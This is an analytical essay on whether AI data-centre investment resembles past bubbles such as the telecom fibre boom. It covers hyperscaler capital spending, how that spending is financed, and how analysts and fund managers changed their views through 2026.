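Goldfarb and Kirsch wanted to know why some new technologies set off bubbles and others don't. Studying only the bubbles can't answer this, just as looking only at the diets of winning racehorses can't show what makes a horse fast. They therefore examined 58 major innovations from 1850 to 1970, with and without bubbles, and read old newspapers to find out what people had expected of each one. They identify four conditions that together make a bubble more likely:

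- uncertainty about who will make money from the technology, and how
- specialised companies, known as pure plays, whose fortunes depend on it
- a story that leads many people to expect the same future
- novice investors who can buy in

The internet met all four conditions. In the early 1990s, venture capitalists with less than five years in the business made 10% of venture investments, and by 2000 newcomers made 40%. Customers of the online broker E*Trade were over seven times more likely to trade with borrowed money than those of the traditional broker Merrill Lynch. The shared story was "get big fast", the idea that a company should lose money to win customers before its rivals did. Odlyzko suspected that the claim of 16-fold yearly traffic growth made this story more convincing, because at that rate nobody could hope to catch the first company in a market.

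The new venture capitalists are the best evidence in this boom that new investors brought in additional money, but they weren't necessarily former sceptics. Some may have been too young to invest before, or may have left older firms to start their own.

The framework has a circularity problem. Goldfarb and Kirsch call a rise and fall in prices a bubble only if many novices bought in and there was an identifiable story, so their bubbles involve novices and stories by definition. A fairer test is whether the four conditions predict any large rise and fall in prices, which Goldfarb and Kirsch call a boom and bust and define without reference to novices or stories.

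In a 2025 interview with Wired, Goldfarb judged that AI met all four of the framework's conditions. The second is the most debatable. CoreWeave does little besides rent out AI computing, but the hyperscalers that do most of the building have large older businesses, so their shares are not a pure bet on AI. The framework predicts what happens to share prices, not to construction.

In *Examining the Relationship between Scientific Publishing Activity and Hype-Driven Financial Bubbles*, Chelikavada and Bennett (2025) looked for statistical patterns in scientists' citations during the dot-com years that might forecast an AI crash. The patterns did not carry over to the AI market. Because the researchers had only one earlier boom to learn from, their result can't show whether AI is different or citations are a poor guide to markets.

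### From falling shares to falling investment

Institutions began selling technology shares in March 2000. Telecom executives took longer to change their minds, or at least what they said in public. Crowe's remarks about the shortage of fibre came after the third quarter of 2000, when the Nasdaq had been falling for at least six months. Annual telecom investment still peaked in 2000 and began to fall in 2001. The delay was therefore a year or less, compared with about two years in the railway boom of the 1840s.

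The way companies raised money probably explains much of the difference. Railway shareholders had to keep paying their instalments, whereas a young telecom company had to keep finding new lenders and shareholders. Level 3's co-founder Kevin O'Hara recalled in IEEE ComSoc's account that the company was spending about $110 million a week, or $5.7 billion a year. A company that depends on outside money and spends it that fast has to slow down soon after investors refuse to provide more. Level 3's shares eventually fell by 95%.

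Debt also made the boom look stronger than it was. Equipment makers lent customers the money to buy their products, an arrangement known as vendor financing. Lucent, a large American manufacturer, agreed in 1998 to finance up to $2 billion of purchases by Winstar, a wireless broadband company that went bankrupt in April 2001. The manufacturer records these purchases as sales, which investors may take as evidence of demand. But the manufacturer lends to win an order, so its willingness to lend reveals less about its beliefs than a bank's would.

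The bankruptcies that followed hurt the surviving carriers, because those that had shed their debts in court could charge less than rivals that were still repaying theirs. By early 2003 there was so much unused capacity that investors who had once funded nearly anything would rarely back a new fibre company, however good its technology or business plan. They were this reluctant even though internet traffic had been doubling every year for most of a decade.

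### What happened to the spare fibre

Much of the fibre stayed dark, or unused, for over ten years. Video streaming and other new uses took up a large part of it in the early 2010s, according to IEEE ComSoc. O'Hara and other executives at Level 3 had expected video to fill their network, and were wrong mainly about the timing. Being roughly ten years early ruined many of the companies that laid the cables, and later users got the capacity cheaply.

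Fibre could sit unused until demand arrived because glass in the ground wears out slowly, and the owner can replace the equipment at each end as technology improves. Analysts expect most AI processors to be useful for only three to five years. If demand for AI arrived ten years late, the chips would no longer be worth having, though the buildings and power connections might be.

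## How fast has AI capital spending grown, and whose money pays for it?

Capital spending by the five largest hyperscalers was 1.2% of American GDP in 2025 and should be about 2.4% in 2026, according to Wachter and Wachter (June 2026). Telecom investment peaked at roughly 1.5% of GDP in 2000. Wachter and Wachter took their figures up to 2025 from company accounts, and those for 2026 mostly from the companies' own forecasts. They estimated 2027 from signed contracts, leases and revenue targets, because no company had published a formal forecast for that year.

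| Year | Capex of the five companies | Growth | Share of US GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $155bn | | 0.6% |
| 2023 | $150bn | −3% | |
| 2024 | $226bn | 51% | 0.8% |
| 2025 | $381bn | 69% | 1.2% |
| 2026 (forecast) | $755bn | 98% | 2.4% |
| 2027 (estimate) | $1,090bn | 44% | 3.4% |

The shares of GDP are somewhat too high because they compare the companies' worldwide spending with American GDP alone. But even if a quarter of the 2026 spending went abroad, the rest would be 1.8% of American GDP, more than telecom spending at its peak. The table also leaves out smaller builders. The AI developer xAI and four companies that rent out AI computing (CoreWeave, Crusoe, IREN and Lambda) together spent another $17 billion in 2024 and $38 billion in 2025.

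### Why published totals differ

In *Hyperscaler capex has quadrupled since GPT-4's release*, the research group Epoch AI puts the same five companies' capital spending in 2025 at nearly half a trillion dollars, over $60 billion more than Wachter and Wachter do. Epoch AI found that this spending had grown by 70% a year since OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023. Wachter and Wachter's totals grew by 59% a year between 2023 and 2025.

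Much of the gap comes from finance leases. A company with a finance lease uses a building or machine for most of its working life and pays in instalments, much as if it had bought it with a loan. Some companies count these leases as capex when the leases begin, while others count only the cash they spend on equipment and buildings. Epoch AI used the companies' filings to add leases and cash spending together for all five. Accounting years also matter, because Microsoft's 2025 figure in the table covers the year to June 2025 and Oracle's the year to May, so both leave out months of rapid growth.

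The choice of definition can change the growth rate of capital spending even more than the total. In the third quarter of 2026, Microsoft's total capex was $45.2 billion, about 30% more than a year earlier. Its cash capex was $39.4 billion, more than double the year before, according to 格隆汇's *Azure业务猛增48%，微软发布“炸裂”业绩* (2026), a Chinese report on the results. The growth rates differ because Microsoft was paying cash for a larger part of what it acquired.

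### The third quarter of 2026

Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta spent over $210 billion in the third quarter, 84% more than a year earlier, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). The companies raised their 2026 guidance substantially during the year.

| Company | Capex, third quarter | 2026 guidance at the start of the year | 2026 guidance in October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $78.7bn | $200bn | $220bn |
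| Alphabet | $51.4bn | $175–185bn | $195–205bn |
| Microsoft | $45.2bn | $140bn or more (outside estimate) | $170bn |
| Meta | $34.9bn | $115–135bn | $135–145bn |
| Total | over $210bn | $640bn or more | $720–740bn |

Microsoft's figure was $5 billion lower in October than in July. Its finance chief, Amy Hood, blamed late deliveries of computing capacity from other companies and told analysts that demand still exceeded supply (Chittum, 2026, *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*). The cut is therefore poor evidence that Microsoft had become more doubtful.

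The guidance may still be too low. Given its spending up to September, Amazon could spend only about $45 billion in the fourth quarter without exceeding its $220 billion forecast, down from $78.7 billion in the third quarter. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, gave no hint of such a drop and repeated the forecast. *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results* (D'Innocenzio, 2026) compares the forecast with the $128 billion Amazon spent in 2025.

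None of the four companies has announced plans to cut back in 2027. Amazon expects to spend "meaningfully more" than in 2026, and Alphabet expects capex to "increase significantly". Meta had said by June that it intended to keep increasing its investment. Microsoft forecast more than $50 billion for the last quarter of 2026, an annual pace of over $200 billion. Alphabet has to spend between $63 billion and $73 billion in that quarter to meet its guidance. If it only kept up that pace, it would spend between $252 billion and $292 billion in 2027, compared with the $255 billion that Wachter and Wachter estimate. Their total for 2027 could easily be too low.

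### Is growth speeding up?

Percentage growth can only slow in a single Bass wave. If we take the published totals at face value, they rule out a single wave, because they grew by 51%, then 69%, then 98%. The next table shows the results under other definitions. Its last row uses averages of analysts' forecasts, collected by the research firm Visible Alpha and cited in *Meta’s revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion* (Gerut, 2026).

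| Measure | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five companies, as published | 51% | 69% | 98% | 44% |
| Amazon, Alphabet and Meta only | 55% | 69% | 75% | 43% |
| Five companies, minus $150bn a year of older spending | | 204% | 162% | 55% |
| Visible Alpha | | | 96% | 52% |

The second row leaves out Microsoft and Oracle because their accounting years don't match the calendar year. Microsoft's 2026 figure is an analysts' estimate that seems to cover the calendar year, so the increase from the 2025 figure probably spans eighteen months instead of twelve. The other three companies use calendar years throughout. Their spending growth still speeds up, but only slightly in 2026, to 75%. With the higher guidance they gave in October, growth that year would be 90%.

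Epoch AI's measure shows even less acceleration. Epoch AI projected $770 billion for 2026 by extending the 70% trend, which implies about $450 billion in 2025. The October guidance plus the $65 billion Oracle had forecast comes to between $785 billion and $805 billion, which is 74% to 79% more than the 2025 figure. True growth on this measure should be a little higher, because most of the guidance excludes finance leases.

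Higher prices could also explain the acceleration. If what companies buy cost 18% more in 2026, after no increase in 2025, then 98% growth in spending means they bought only 69% more, the same increase as the year before. For Amazon, Alphabet and Meta, a 4% price rise would be enough to explain the acceleration in the June figures. Hood said that about three quarters of Microsoft's capex in the third quarter went on short-lived equipment, mainly processors, and that this included higher memory and storage costs (陆 (2026), in *微软最新财报出炉*). If prices rose only for such equipment, they would have to rise by about 23% to raise the average by 18%.

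Whether growth appears to accelerate depends most on how the companies' older spending is treated. Wachter and Wachter treat the capex of 2022 and 2023, about $150 billion a year, as the level before the boom. Subtracting it leaves $76 billion for 2024, $231 billion for 2025 and $605 billion for 2026. Those increases are 204% and then 162%, so growth no longer accelerates.

The result therefore depends on how much the companies spent on everything except AI, which they don't publish. If that spending was steady at more than about $116 billion a year, AI spending grew more slowly in 2026 than in 2025, and if it was steady at less, AI spending grew faster. With the October guidance, the threshold is about $133 billion. The true figure could be on either side, because some of the $150 billion was already for AI, and nobody outside the companies knows how their other spending has changed since.

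A single wave can even fit the remaining figures exactly. If converts spend every year and convert purely by imitation, a curve with q of about 1.2 passes through $76 billion, $231 billion and $605 billion. With the older spending added back, the curve predicts total capex of $1.34 trillion in 2027 and a plateau of about $2.2 trillion a year. Neither forecast is very reliable, because a curve with three adjustable parameters will fit almost any three rising numbers, and early data barely constrain M. But because one wave fits exactly, growth rates alone can't show that a second pool has arrived.

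Both forecasts for 2027 imply much slower growth, which would be the first slowdown of the boom in the published totals. Analysts' forecasts have been too low so far, but to grow by 98% again, the five companies would have to spend about $1.5 trillion, which is about $300 billion or more above the forecasts. A slowdown could mean that few sceptics are left to convert, but a shortage of electricity or cash would explain it equally well.

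### Whose money it is

The sources of the money might show whether new pools have arrived, even if growth rates can't. The table lists prominent examples from each pool, which are not necessarily the first or the largest.

| Capital pool | Date | Example | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corporate cash | 2024 | Capex of the five hyperscalers | $226bn |
| Venture funds | October 2024 | Investment round in OpenAI | $6.6bn |
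| State-backed funds | January 2025 | Abu Dhabi's MGX in the Stargate project | Part of a planned $500bn |
| Private credit and leases | From October 2025 | Outside investors' share of two Meta sites | About $33bn |
| Bonds | October 2025 | Meta's bond sale | $30bn |
| New shares in a listed company | July to September 2026 | Alphabet's share sales | $12.4bn |
| Stock-market listings | November 2026 | Anthropic's first share sale | $81.3bn |

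Venture funds backed AI companies early, but not clearly before corporate investors did. Microsoft, for example, put $1 billion into OpenAI in 2019. Venture funds also had far too little money to build the data centres. OpenAI's October 2024 funding round, led by the venture firm Thrive Capital, was among the largest ever at the time but equalled 3% of the five hyperscalers' capex that year. Most of this money reaches data centres indirectly, when AI companies use it to rent computing from the hyperscalers.

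State-backed funds invested before the largest bond sales. MGX, an investment company backed by Abu Dhabi's government, joined OpenAI, SoftBank and Oracle in January 2025 as a founding investor in Stargate, which planned to spend up to $500 billion on American data centres over four years. The partners had not raised most of the money.

Private credit means loans and similar investments that funds make directly, without a bank or the bond market. In October 2025, funds run by Blue Owl Capital agreed to own 80% of a data centre that Meta was building in Louisiana. Fitzgerald describes similar terms for a site in Texas. Meta owns 20% of each site and will rent one from 2028 and the other from 2029. The two projects should cost $41 billion, of which outside investors will provide about $33 billion. Little or none of that $33 billion should appear in Meta's capex during construction. The more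 hyperscalers rely on such deals, the more their capex understates how much they are having built.

Bonds became a major source of funding in the autumn of 2025, when Meta sold $30 billion of them in one sale. Oracle followed in February 2026 with a $50 billion financing programme, which Wachter and Wachter link to its plans for the year to May 2027. In the third quarter of 2026, Alphabet sold $28.7 billion of bonds and similar notes and $12.4 billion of new shares, according to *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit* (Rijo, 2026). A year earlier, Alphabet had been buying back its own shares.

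Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, listed on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. It sold 980 million shares at $83 each and raised $81.3 billion, a record according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). SpaceX, the rocket company that also develops AI, set the previous record in June, when it raised about $75 billion. The memory-chip maker SK Hynix raised $26.5 billion in July. Not all of this money is for data centres, and what Anthropic raised may count towards capital spending only when a cloud company spends it.

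Anthropic's shares opened at $111.50 and closed at $97.17, 17% above the offer price (ABC News, *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*, 2026). Anyone who bought at the opening price had lost 13% by the close. Investors still paid more than Anthropic had asked, at a time when American share indexes were at seven-month lows (Stan, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*, 2026).

Small shareholders provided at most about $16 billion of the money in Anthropic's offering, because the company set aside no more than 20% of the shares for them (Revell, 2026, *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO*). Institutions provided the rest. Many small investors had already invested in the AI boom through pension and index funds that hold shares in Alphabet, Amazon and Microsoft.

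### Did new investors convert, or did the old money run short?

Companies usually spend their own cash first, then borrow, and sell new shares last because that dilutes the existing owners. Alphabet has now used all three sources in roughly this order, and it could have done so even if bond buyers and shareholders had been willing to fund AI from the start.

Free cash flow, the cash a business generates minus its capex, shows when a company's own money runs short. The combined free cash flow of Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta fell 70%, from $209.1 billion in the year to September 2025 to $62.4 billion in the year to September 2026. Of the four, only Microsoft had positive free cash flow in the third quarter of 2026.

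Amazon's free cash flow fell the most steeply. It dropped from $38.2 billion in 2024 to $11.2 billion in 2025, according to the company's February results (Amazon, 2026), and by the year to September 2026 it had become an outflow of $42.4 billion. Cash from operations rose by $37.6 billion from the year before, but net spending on property and equipment rose by $94.8 billion, according to the October results (Amazon, 2026). The extra cash therefore covered about 40% of the extra investment. Jassy told analysts that Amazon "can fund this plan."

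Alphabet's free cash flow in the third quarter was −$9.1 billion, after it paid a European fine of $5.2 billion and added $3.2 billion to inventory, partly AI chips for sale to customers. Without those two items it would have nearly broken even, so its finances were less strained than they looked. Alphabet raised $41.1 billion from bonds, notes and shares in the same quarter, more than four times the shortfall, so it was evidently also preparing for larger bills.

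These dates suggest a different answer for each pool. The hyperscalers had plenty of cash in 2023, yet their capex fell slightly that year, so an earlier source of funds running out can't explain why they spent 51% more in 2024. Executives may have decided that building more was worthwhile or that letting rivals build alone was too risky, or they may finally have been able to get the chips they wanted. Corporate cash fits the conversion explanation better than the other pools do, but the figures don't show which of these reasons mattered.

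Bonds and private credit are harder to interpret. Meta still had free cash flow of $10.6 billion in the third quarter of 2025, just before its bond sale and the Louisiana deal, but it expected much larger bills. Those bills explain why Meta sought money when it did, but they don't show whether lenders would have refused a year earlier. There is no sign that lenders ever turned down a hyperscaler with a strong credit rating, and many were lending against Meta's rent payments, whatever they thought of AI.

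New shares fit the shortage explanation more closely. Alphabet's third-quarter share sales came during two consecutive quarters of negative free cash flow. Buyers of new shares also depend on future profits far more than bond buyers do, so they need to be more optimistic. But a buyer may already have owned Alphabet for years. Researchers could use trading records from the dot-com boom to separate institutions from individuals, and a similar breakdown of who bought these shares would show how much of the money was new.

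Most small shareholders could not buy Anthropic's shares before November 2026, however much they believed in the company. They invested when Anthropic decided to sell to them, so the listing date provides almost no evidence of when they became convinced.

The evidence therefore gives only weak support to the idea that sceptics converted in one pool of capital after another. It more strongly supports the idea that the boom now depends on outside investors who can refuse to fund it. On 29 October 2026 Alphabet's shares fell by almost 13%, cutting its market value by about $500 billion, after disappointing results that included slower growth in search advertising. Alphabet could have ignored such a fall when it paid for everything from its own cash, but at the lower price it has to issue about 15% more shares to raise the same amount.

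### Spending that companies have already promised

A loss of confidence would take a long time to show up in capex. At the end of September, Alphabet had $924.4 billion of purchase commitments, which are contracts to buy things in future years, including chips, servers, electricity and video rights (Rijo 2026, *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3*, citing Alphabet's quarterly filing). It had also signed $130.5 billion of data-centre and energy leases that had not yet started.

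Alphabet's purchase commitments equal more than four and a half years of capex at the 2026 rate, but some are for running costs such as electricity and video rights. Suppose, for illustration, that three quarters of the total is for equipment and buildings and that the bills are spread evenly over five years. Alphabet would then spend about $139 billion a year on capex without signing another contract. That is 30% less than in 2026, a serious fall, but far smaller than the collapse in spending at telecom companies that ran out of lenders.

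Alphabet's purchase commitments resemble the calls on British railway shares, which kept construction going after investors had lost their enthusiasm, but they may be less binding in practice. Railway companies left many of their planned lines unbuilt, and a chip maker might agree to delay or shrink an order to avoid losing a customer as large as Alphabet. Alphabet's own customers had signed contracts worth $567.7 billion with it, about 61% of what it had promised to buy. If those customers can't pay, Alphabet will have to cover more of its commitments from its other businesses or renegotiate them.

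Rijo reports that Alphabet has also guaranteed $98.5 billion of other firms' bills for data centres and power equipment. If a tenant stops paying rent, Alphabet has to pay it, so lenders can rely on Alphabet's credit instead of the tenant's. The guarantees cost Alphabet little while the boom lasts, but it would have to pay when tenants fail, which is also when raising money would be hardest.

Commitments are a better sign than capex of a change of mind. In the railway boom, new authorisations collapsed while construction continued at a high level. If Alphabet's total commitments shrink because it is paying for old orders faster than it places new ones, its executives have probably become more cautious, even if capex is still setting records. The total could also shrink because suppliers have caught up and Alphabet no longer needs to order years ahead.

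## Who has changed their mind about AI investment, and when?

Analysts publish forecasts of capital spending every quarter, fund managers answer a monthly survey, and several well-known sceptics have put their reasons in writing. These records show what people thought and when, so there is no need to infer belief from spending. Most come from people who analyse or invest in shares, and they reveal much less about the lenders and executives who also had to be convinced.

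### Analysts kept guessing too low

Analysts' forecasts of hyperscaler capex were far too low for 2026, as they had been for 2024 and 2025. The consensus was $465 billion in October 2025 and $527 billion that December, according to Goldman Sachs' *Why AI Companies May Invest More than $500 Billion in 2026* (2025). In February 2026 the four largest companies forecast a combined total of about $650 billion (The Wealth Advisor, 2026), and by October they had raised this to $720–740 billion. The December consensus was at least $193 billion too low, or more if it also covered Oracle.

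Analysts also expected spending growth to slow when it was about to speed up. In December 2025 they expected yearly growth to fall from 75% in the third quarter of 2025 to 25% by the end of 2026. In the third quarter of 2026 the four largest companies spent 84% more than a year earlier.

Errors in one direction can be a sign that people are slow to change their minds. Suppose an analyst forecasts $400 billion when the available evidence already points to $600 billion, and closes a quarter of the remaining gap every three months. The forecast rises to $450 billion, $488 billion, $516 billion and $537 billion over the year. In general, after n revisions

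remaining error = first error × (1 − k)^n

where k is the share of the gap that the analyst closes each time. Every revision is upward and every forecast is too low. An analyst who used all the evidence at once would go straight to $600 billion, and later revisions would be as likely to go down as up.

But analysts may just have followed cautious company guidance, and the timing of the 2026 revisions supports this explanation. The December consensus missed roughly $200 billion of spending. Companies announced about $123 billion of that in one round a few weeks later, and added the other $70 billion to $90 billion during the year. They may not have decided on the later spending by December, in which case no analyst could have known about it. Executives also have a reason to forecast low, since it is easier to raise a forecast in July than to explain a shortfall. If the executives themselves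 spent more than they expected, they were the ones who changed their minds, and only internal budgets would show it.

Goldman Sachs' researchers came closer by ignoring company plans and looking at earlier technology booms, in which investment had peaked at 1.5% of GDP or more. On that basis they thought the consensus of $527 billion could be as much as $200 billion too low. The higher figure, $727 billion, is within the range of the October guidance, though they offered it as a possibility, not a forecast.

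An analyst can expect companies to spend $700 billion and still think the money will be wasted. Capex forecasts therefore reflect how committed analysts think companies are to AI, and share prices are a better guide to what investors believe about profits. In 2025, up to mid-December, the AI infrastructure shares that Goldman Sachs followed returned 44% on average, while forecasts of the companies' profits rose by 9%. Investors were therefore paying about 32% more for each dollar of expected profit than at the start of the year.

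Investors were also becoming choosier. Between June and December 2025, the average correlation between the hyperscalers' share prices fell from 80% to 20%, as investors left companies that were borrowing to build and rewarded those that could connect their capex to sales. Early in 2026, Microsoft's shares had their biggest fall in almost six years because of concern about how long its investments would take to pay off. Meta's shares jumped more than 11% after it announced its spending plans, although similar news had pushed them down three months earlier. These shareholders are judging companies one at a time, so it makes little sense to sort them into believers and sceptics about AI as a whole.

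Analysts have learned to expect more growth. They began 2024 and 2025 forecasting 20% for the year, but by the autumn of 2026 their average forecast for 2027 was 52%. If growth in 2027 is well below that, it will be the first time they have greatly overestimated it rather than underestimated it, which the conversion hypothesis predicts will happen once most of the money has come in.

### How the fund manager survey works

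Bank of America (BofA) surveys between about 160 and 200 professional investors each month. Its most widely reported result on technology is the "net overweight", which is the percentage of managers who are overweight in technology minus the percentage who are underweight. A manager is overweight if they hold a larger share of technology than their benchmark, usually the index against which clients judge their results. The net figure doesn't measure how far managers are from their benchmarks, so one with slightly more than the benchmark's share counts the same as one with twice that share.

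In November 2026 the net overweight fell from 37% to 12%. *Investors slashed tech exposure allocations by most since 2006* (John, 2026) reports 169 respondents, so the fall could have come from a quarter of them (about 42) moving from overweight to neutral, or from as few as an eighth (about 21) moving from overweight to underweight.

The respondents are not a random sample, but if they were, a result of 52% would have a margin of error of about 7.5 percentage points. A 25-point fall in the net overweight is too large to put down to chance, but many of the smaller monthly changes that make headlines could be chance.

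The respondents to the November survey managed $461 billion, less than eight months of capex at the four largest hyperscalers. They held 3.6% of it in cash, or about $17 billion, enough for roughly a week of that capex. Thousands of other managers did not take part, but if they hold similarly little cash, they can buy more AI shares only by selling something else. Most of the shares they buy already exist, so buying them puts no money into data centres.

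### Swings since 2024

The table gives results for selected months. The middle column is the percentage who say that companies in general are investing too much, minus the percentage who say too little. The news reports do not always make clear that this is a net figure.

| Survey | Net overweight in technology | Companies are overinvesting | AI stocks are in a bubble |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | 36% | | |
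| March 2024 | 26% | | 40% |
| August 2025 | 10% | | 41% |
| September 2025 | 20% | | |
| November 2025 | | 20% | 53% |
| December 2025 | | 14% | |
| January 2026 | 19% | | |
| February 2026 | 5% | 35% | |
| April 2026 | 14% | | |
| May 2026 | 33% | | |
| July 2026 | | | 43% |
| September 2026 | 30% | 33% | |
| October 2026 | 37% | | |
| November 2026 | 12% | 38% | |

Fund managers seem to have come round to technology early. InvestorDaily reported in March 2024 that they had been overweight in the sector for 12 months. That dates the change to around March 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4 and the hyperscalers' capex had not yet started to rise. The conversion hypothesis predicts this order, with shareholders convinced before companies spend, although technology shares had attractions besides AI.

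Fund managers' later moves do not look like conversion. In February 2024 the overweight reached its highest level since August 2020 (Trustnet, 2024), and a month later it was down by 10 points. In August 2024 managers moved out of shares in general, including technology (Trustnet, 2024). The overweight did not return to 20% until September 2025, when it was at its highest since July 2024 (Lloyds Bank's *Fund managers pile into tech stocks despite record overvaluation fears*, 2025). From February 2024 to November 2026 it fell from 36% to 12%, while yearly capex more than tripled.

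Many of the swings had little to do with AI. BofA's *Global Fund Manager Survey* (2025) recorded the largest ever drop in holdings of American shares that March, and attributed it to fears of a trade war and stagflation. By July those fears had passed, and technology holdings rose at their fastest rate in 16 years, according to interactive investor's *Here’s where professional investors are piling in* (2025). The net overweight in technology jumped from 14% to 33% in May 2026 as worries about the Iran conflict eased. The net overweight in shares of all kinds rose by 37 points that month, nearly twice as much, according to Jackson's *Fund managers make record bet on equities as Iran fears fade* (2026).

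In February 2026, by contrast, fund managers were enthusiastic about the economy but doubtful about AI spending. Their technology overweight dropped from 19% to 5%, while their overweight in shares generally reached its highest level since December 2024, according to atranicapital (2026), in *February 2026 Bank of America Global Fund Manager Survey*. A record 35% said that companies were overinvesting. Managers now wanted companies to strengthen their finances before spending more, according to Masoni (2026), in *Global investors stay 'uber-bullish' but warn companies are overinvesting*. Interactive investor noted that some widely followed global funds had already backed away from the "Magnificent Seven", the largest American technology companies.

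The hyperscalers still raised their 2026 spending guidance over the following months, and by May the managers had moved back into technology. This group of investors could therefore turn against AI spending without slowing it, at least in early 2026, when the companies were still paying for most of it with their own cash.

Lichtenberg (2025), in *For the first time in 20 years, AI bubble fears*, reports that the November 2025 survey was the first since August 2005 in which more managers thought companies were investing too much than too little. The rise in the middle column does not necessarily mean that managers have become more sceptical, because a manager can give a different answer without changing their mind. Someone who has always thought $500 billion a year was about right for AI would have called spending too low in 2024, when it was $226 billion, and too high in 2026, when it was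 over $700 billion.

Many managers may have raised their idea of the right amount of investment as spending grew, which would be a kind of conversion that the survey doesn't record. Hyperscaler capex roughly doubled between 2025 and 2026, yet the share of managers who said companies were overinvesting rose only from 20% to 38%. If every manager had kept a fixed idea of the right amount, most of them might have switched to that view. The wording of the question weakens this argument, because it asks about investment by all companies, and most companies did not double their spending.

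Answers about a bubble have a similar problem. In March 2024, 40% of fund managers said that AI stocks were in a bubble and 45% said they were not, according to InvestmentNews' *Investors are in a risk-on mood*. In August 2025, 41% saw a bubble and 52% did not (interactive investor's *Fund managers stay bullish despite tariff and AI fears*). The share who saw one rose to 54% in October 2025. In July 2026, 43% saw a bubble and 48% did not (Baxter (2026), in *Revealed*). Prices were much higher by July 2026, so managers who hadn't changed their minds about what the shares were worth should have been more inclined to see a bubble.

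The survey also asks managers to name the biggest risk to markets. The share who chose an AI bubble fell from 45% in November 2025 to 38% in December (atranicapital, 2025, *December 2025 Bank of America Global Fund Manager Survey*) and 25% in February 2026. It was 28% in June (Baxter, 2026, *Why fund managers are still bullish*), 45% in July and 32% in August. Each manager can choose only one risk, so a scare about inflation or bonds lowers this share even if managers are just as worried about AI.

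The survey shows repeated swings in the technology overweight. These fit neither successive waves of conversion, in which the overweight would rise and then stay up, nor a steady drift, in which it would move mostly in one direction. However, the survey covers only one pool of capital, and pension funds or bond buyers could have converted one after another without the survey recording it.

### The reversal of November 2026

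In October 2026 managers' overweight position in technology stocks was the largest since August 2020, but 陆 reports that 45% expected an AI bubble in 2027 and 42% did not. Alphabet's shares fell by almost 13% on 29 October. The Nasdaq lost more than 5% that month and apparently another 3% in the first half of November, amid worries that companies would slow their spending on data centres after the American midterm elections. BofA ran its next survey from 6 to 12 November.

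| Answer | October | November |
|---|---|---|
| Net overweight in technology | 37% | 12% |
| Expect a hyperscaler to announce a capex cut within six months | 30% | 52% |
| Name an AI bubble as the biggest risk | 23% | 34% |
| Net overweight in shares overall | 44% | 41% |
| Cash as a share of assets | 3.9% | 3.6% |

The first row is the largest monthly fall since June 2006. The last two rows show that managers were staying in the stock market, and only 3% expected a recession. Their doubts were specifically about AI spending. Asked what companies should do with their cash, 42% chose strengthening balance sheets, 33% payouts to shareholders and 16% more investment, according to Коммерсантъ's *Bank of America* (2026). *Fund Managers Cut Their Tech Overweight by the Most Since 2006* (2026) reports that the 16% was the lowest share since May 2020. BofA's strategist Michael Hartnett summed up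 the survey as "Euphoria on boom & AI over", quoted in EconoTimes' *Fund Managers Cut Technology Overweight to 12% Amid AI Spending Concerns* (2026).

The 52% who expected a capex cut need not have expected total spending to fall. A manager who gives each of five hyperscalers an independent 13% chance of announcing a cut should think at least one cut is slightly more likely than not. At about the same time, analysts were forecasting 52% growth in total spending for 2027, and the two groups could both be right. It is unclear whether a small reduction caused by late suppliers, like Microsoft's in October, counts as a cut.

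Comparisons with the summer exaggerate the change. In July, 61% of managers expected no hyperscaler to announce a cut in 2026. The figure was 71% in August, according to Jones (2026), in *Investors shrug off AI fears and turn bullish in August*, and 79% in September, according to 金融界's *美银9月全球基金经理调查* (2026). Less of the year remained each time, so the increase doesn't necessarily show growing confidence. The question asked in October and November covered the next six months both times, so the rise from 30% to 52% is a real change of opinion. That period also includes early 2027, when companies will announce their plans for the year.

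Share prices fell before the managers answered, so some managers may have been reacting to their losses. But they also had news to consider, including Alphabet's disappointing results and the hyperscalers' shrinking free cash flow. Their views on debt had been shifting for longer. In February, 43% thought a credit crisis was most likely to start in private equity or private credit. By September, AI capex was the leading answer, with 42%. In November, 38% chose the hyperscalers' bonds and 30% chose private credit. The managers' views on debt matter more for data centres than their technology overweight does, because the hyperscalers now need bond buyers.

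A week after the survey closed, institutions bought at least $65 billion of shares in Anthropic's stock-market listing, equal to 14% of all the assets the survey's respondents managed. The buyers may have been other institutions with different opinions, or they may have been respondents who preferred companies that develop AI to companies that build data centres. Managers could also have sold other technology shares to make room for Anthropic's, but their cash would then probably have risen before the listing, and it fell.

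None of the four largest spenders had announced a cut for 2027 by early December, so the managers who expected one either didn't believe the companies' plans or had another company in mind. Their prediction runs until about mid-May 2027. The drop in February reversed within three months, and this one may too. If it lasts, it should have more effect than February's, because Alphabet has started to pay for part of its spending by selling new shares.

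### Sceptics who published their reasons

In June 2024 Jim Covello, the head of stock research at Goldman Sachs, argued in the bank's report *Gen AI: Too Much Spend, Too Little Benefit?* that AI would have to solve very complex problems to justify about $1 trillion of investment. He contrasted AI, which he saw as an expensive way to replace low-wage work, with the internet, which had replaced expensive ways of doing things with cheap ones. Covello still advised investors to keep their shares in the companies that supplied AI infrastructure, because bubbles can take a long time to burst, so investors could follow his advice without believing in AI.

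Covello also thought enthusiasm might fade if important uses did not become apparent within 12 to 18 months, by December 2025 at the latest. The survey that first showed a majority of opinion against more investment came out in November 2025. But 53% of managers in the same survey said AI was already making workers more productive, so their objection to more spending was not that AI was useless. Lichtenberg reports that they were worried about the size of the boom and how companies were financing it.

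David Cahn, a partner at the venture capital firm Sequoia, published *AI's $600B Question* in the same month as Covello's report. Cahn started from yearly sales of about $150 billion at Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips. Chips are about half the cost of a data centre, so the total bill would be $300 billion. The companies that rent the computing need a profit margin too, which Cahn put at 50%, so customers would have to pay

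$150 billion × 2 × 2 = $600 billion

a year. If we apply the second step to the $755 billion of capex forecast for 2026, customers would have to pay about $1.5 trillion, though some of that capex isn't for AI. Cahn never doubted that AI would be valuable, and Sequoia had itself invested in OpenAI. The doubt was about whether the data centres would pay. In the later essay that attributed some companies' spending to hopes of AGI, Cahn still had not been won over.

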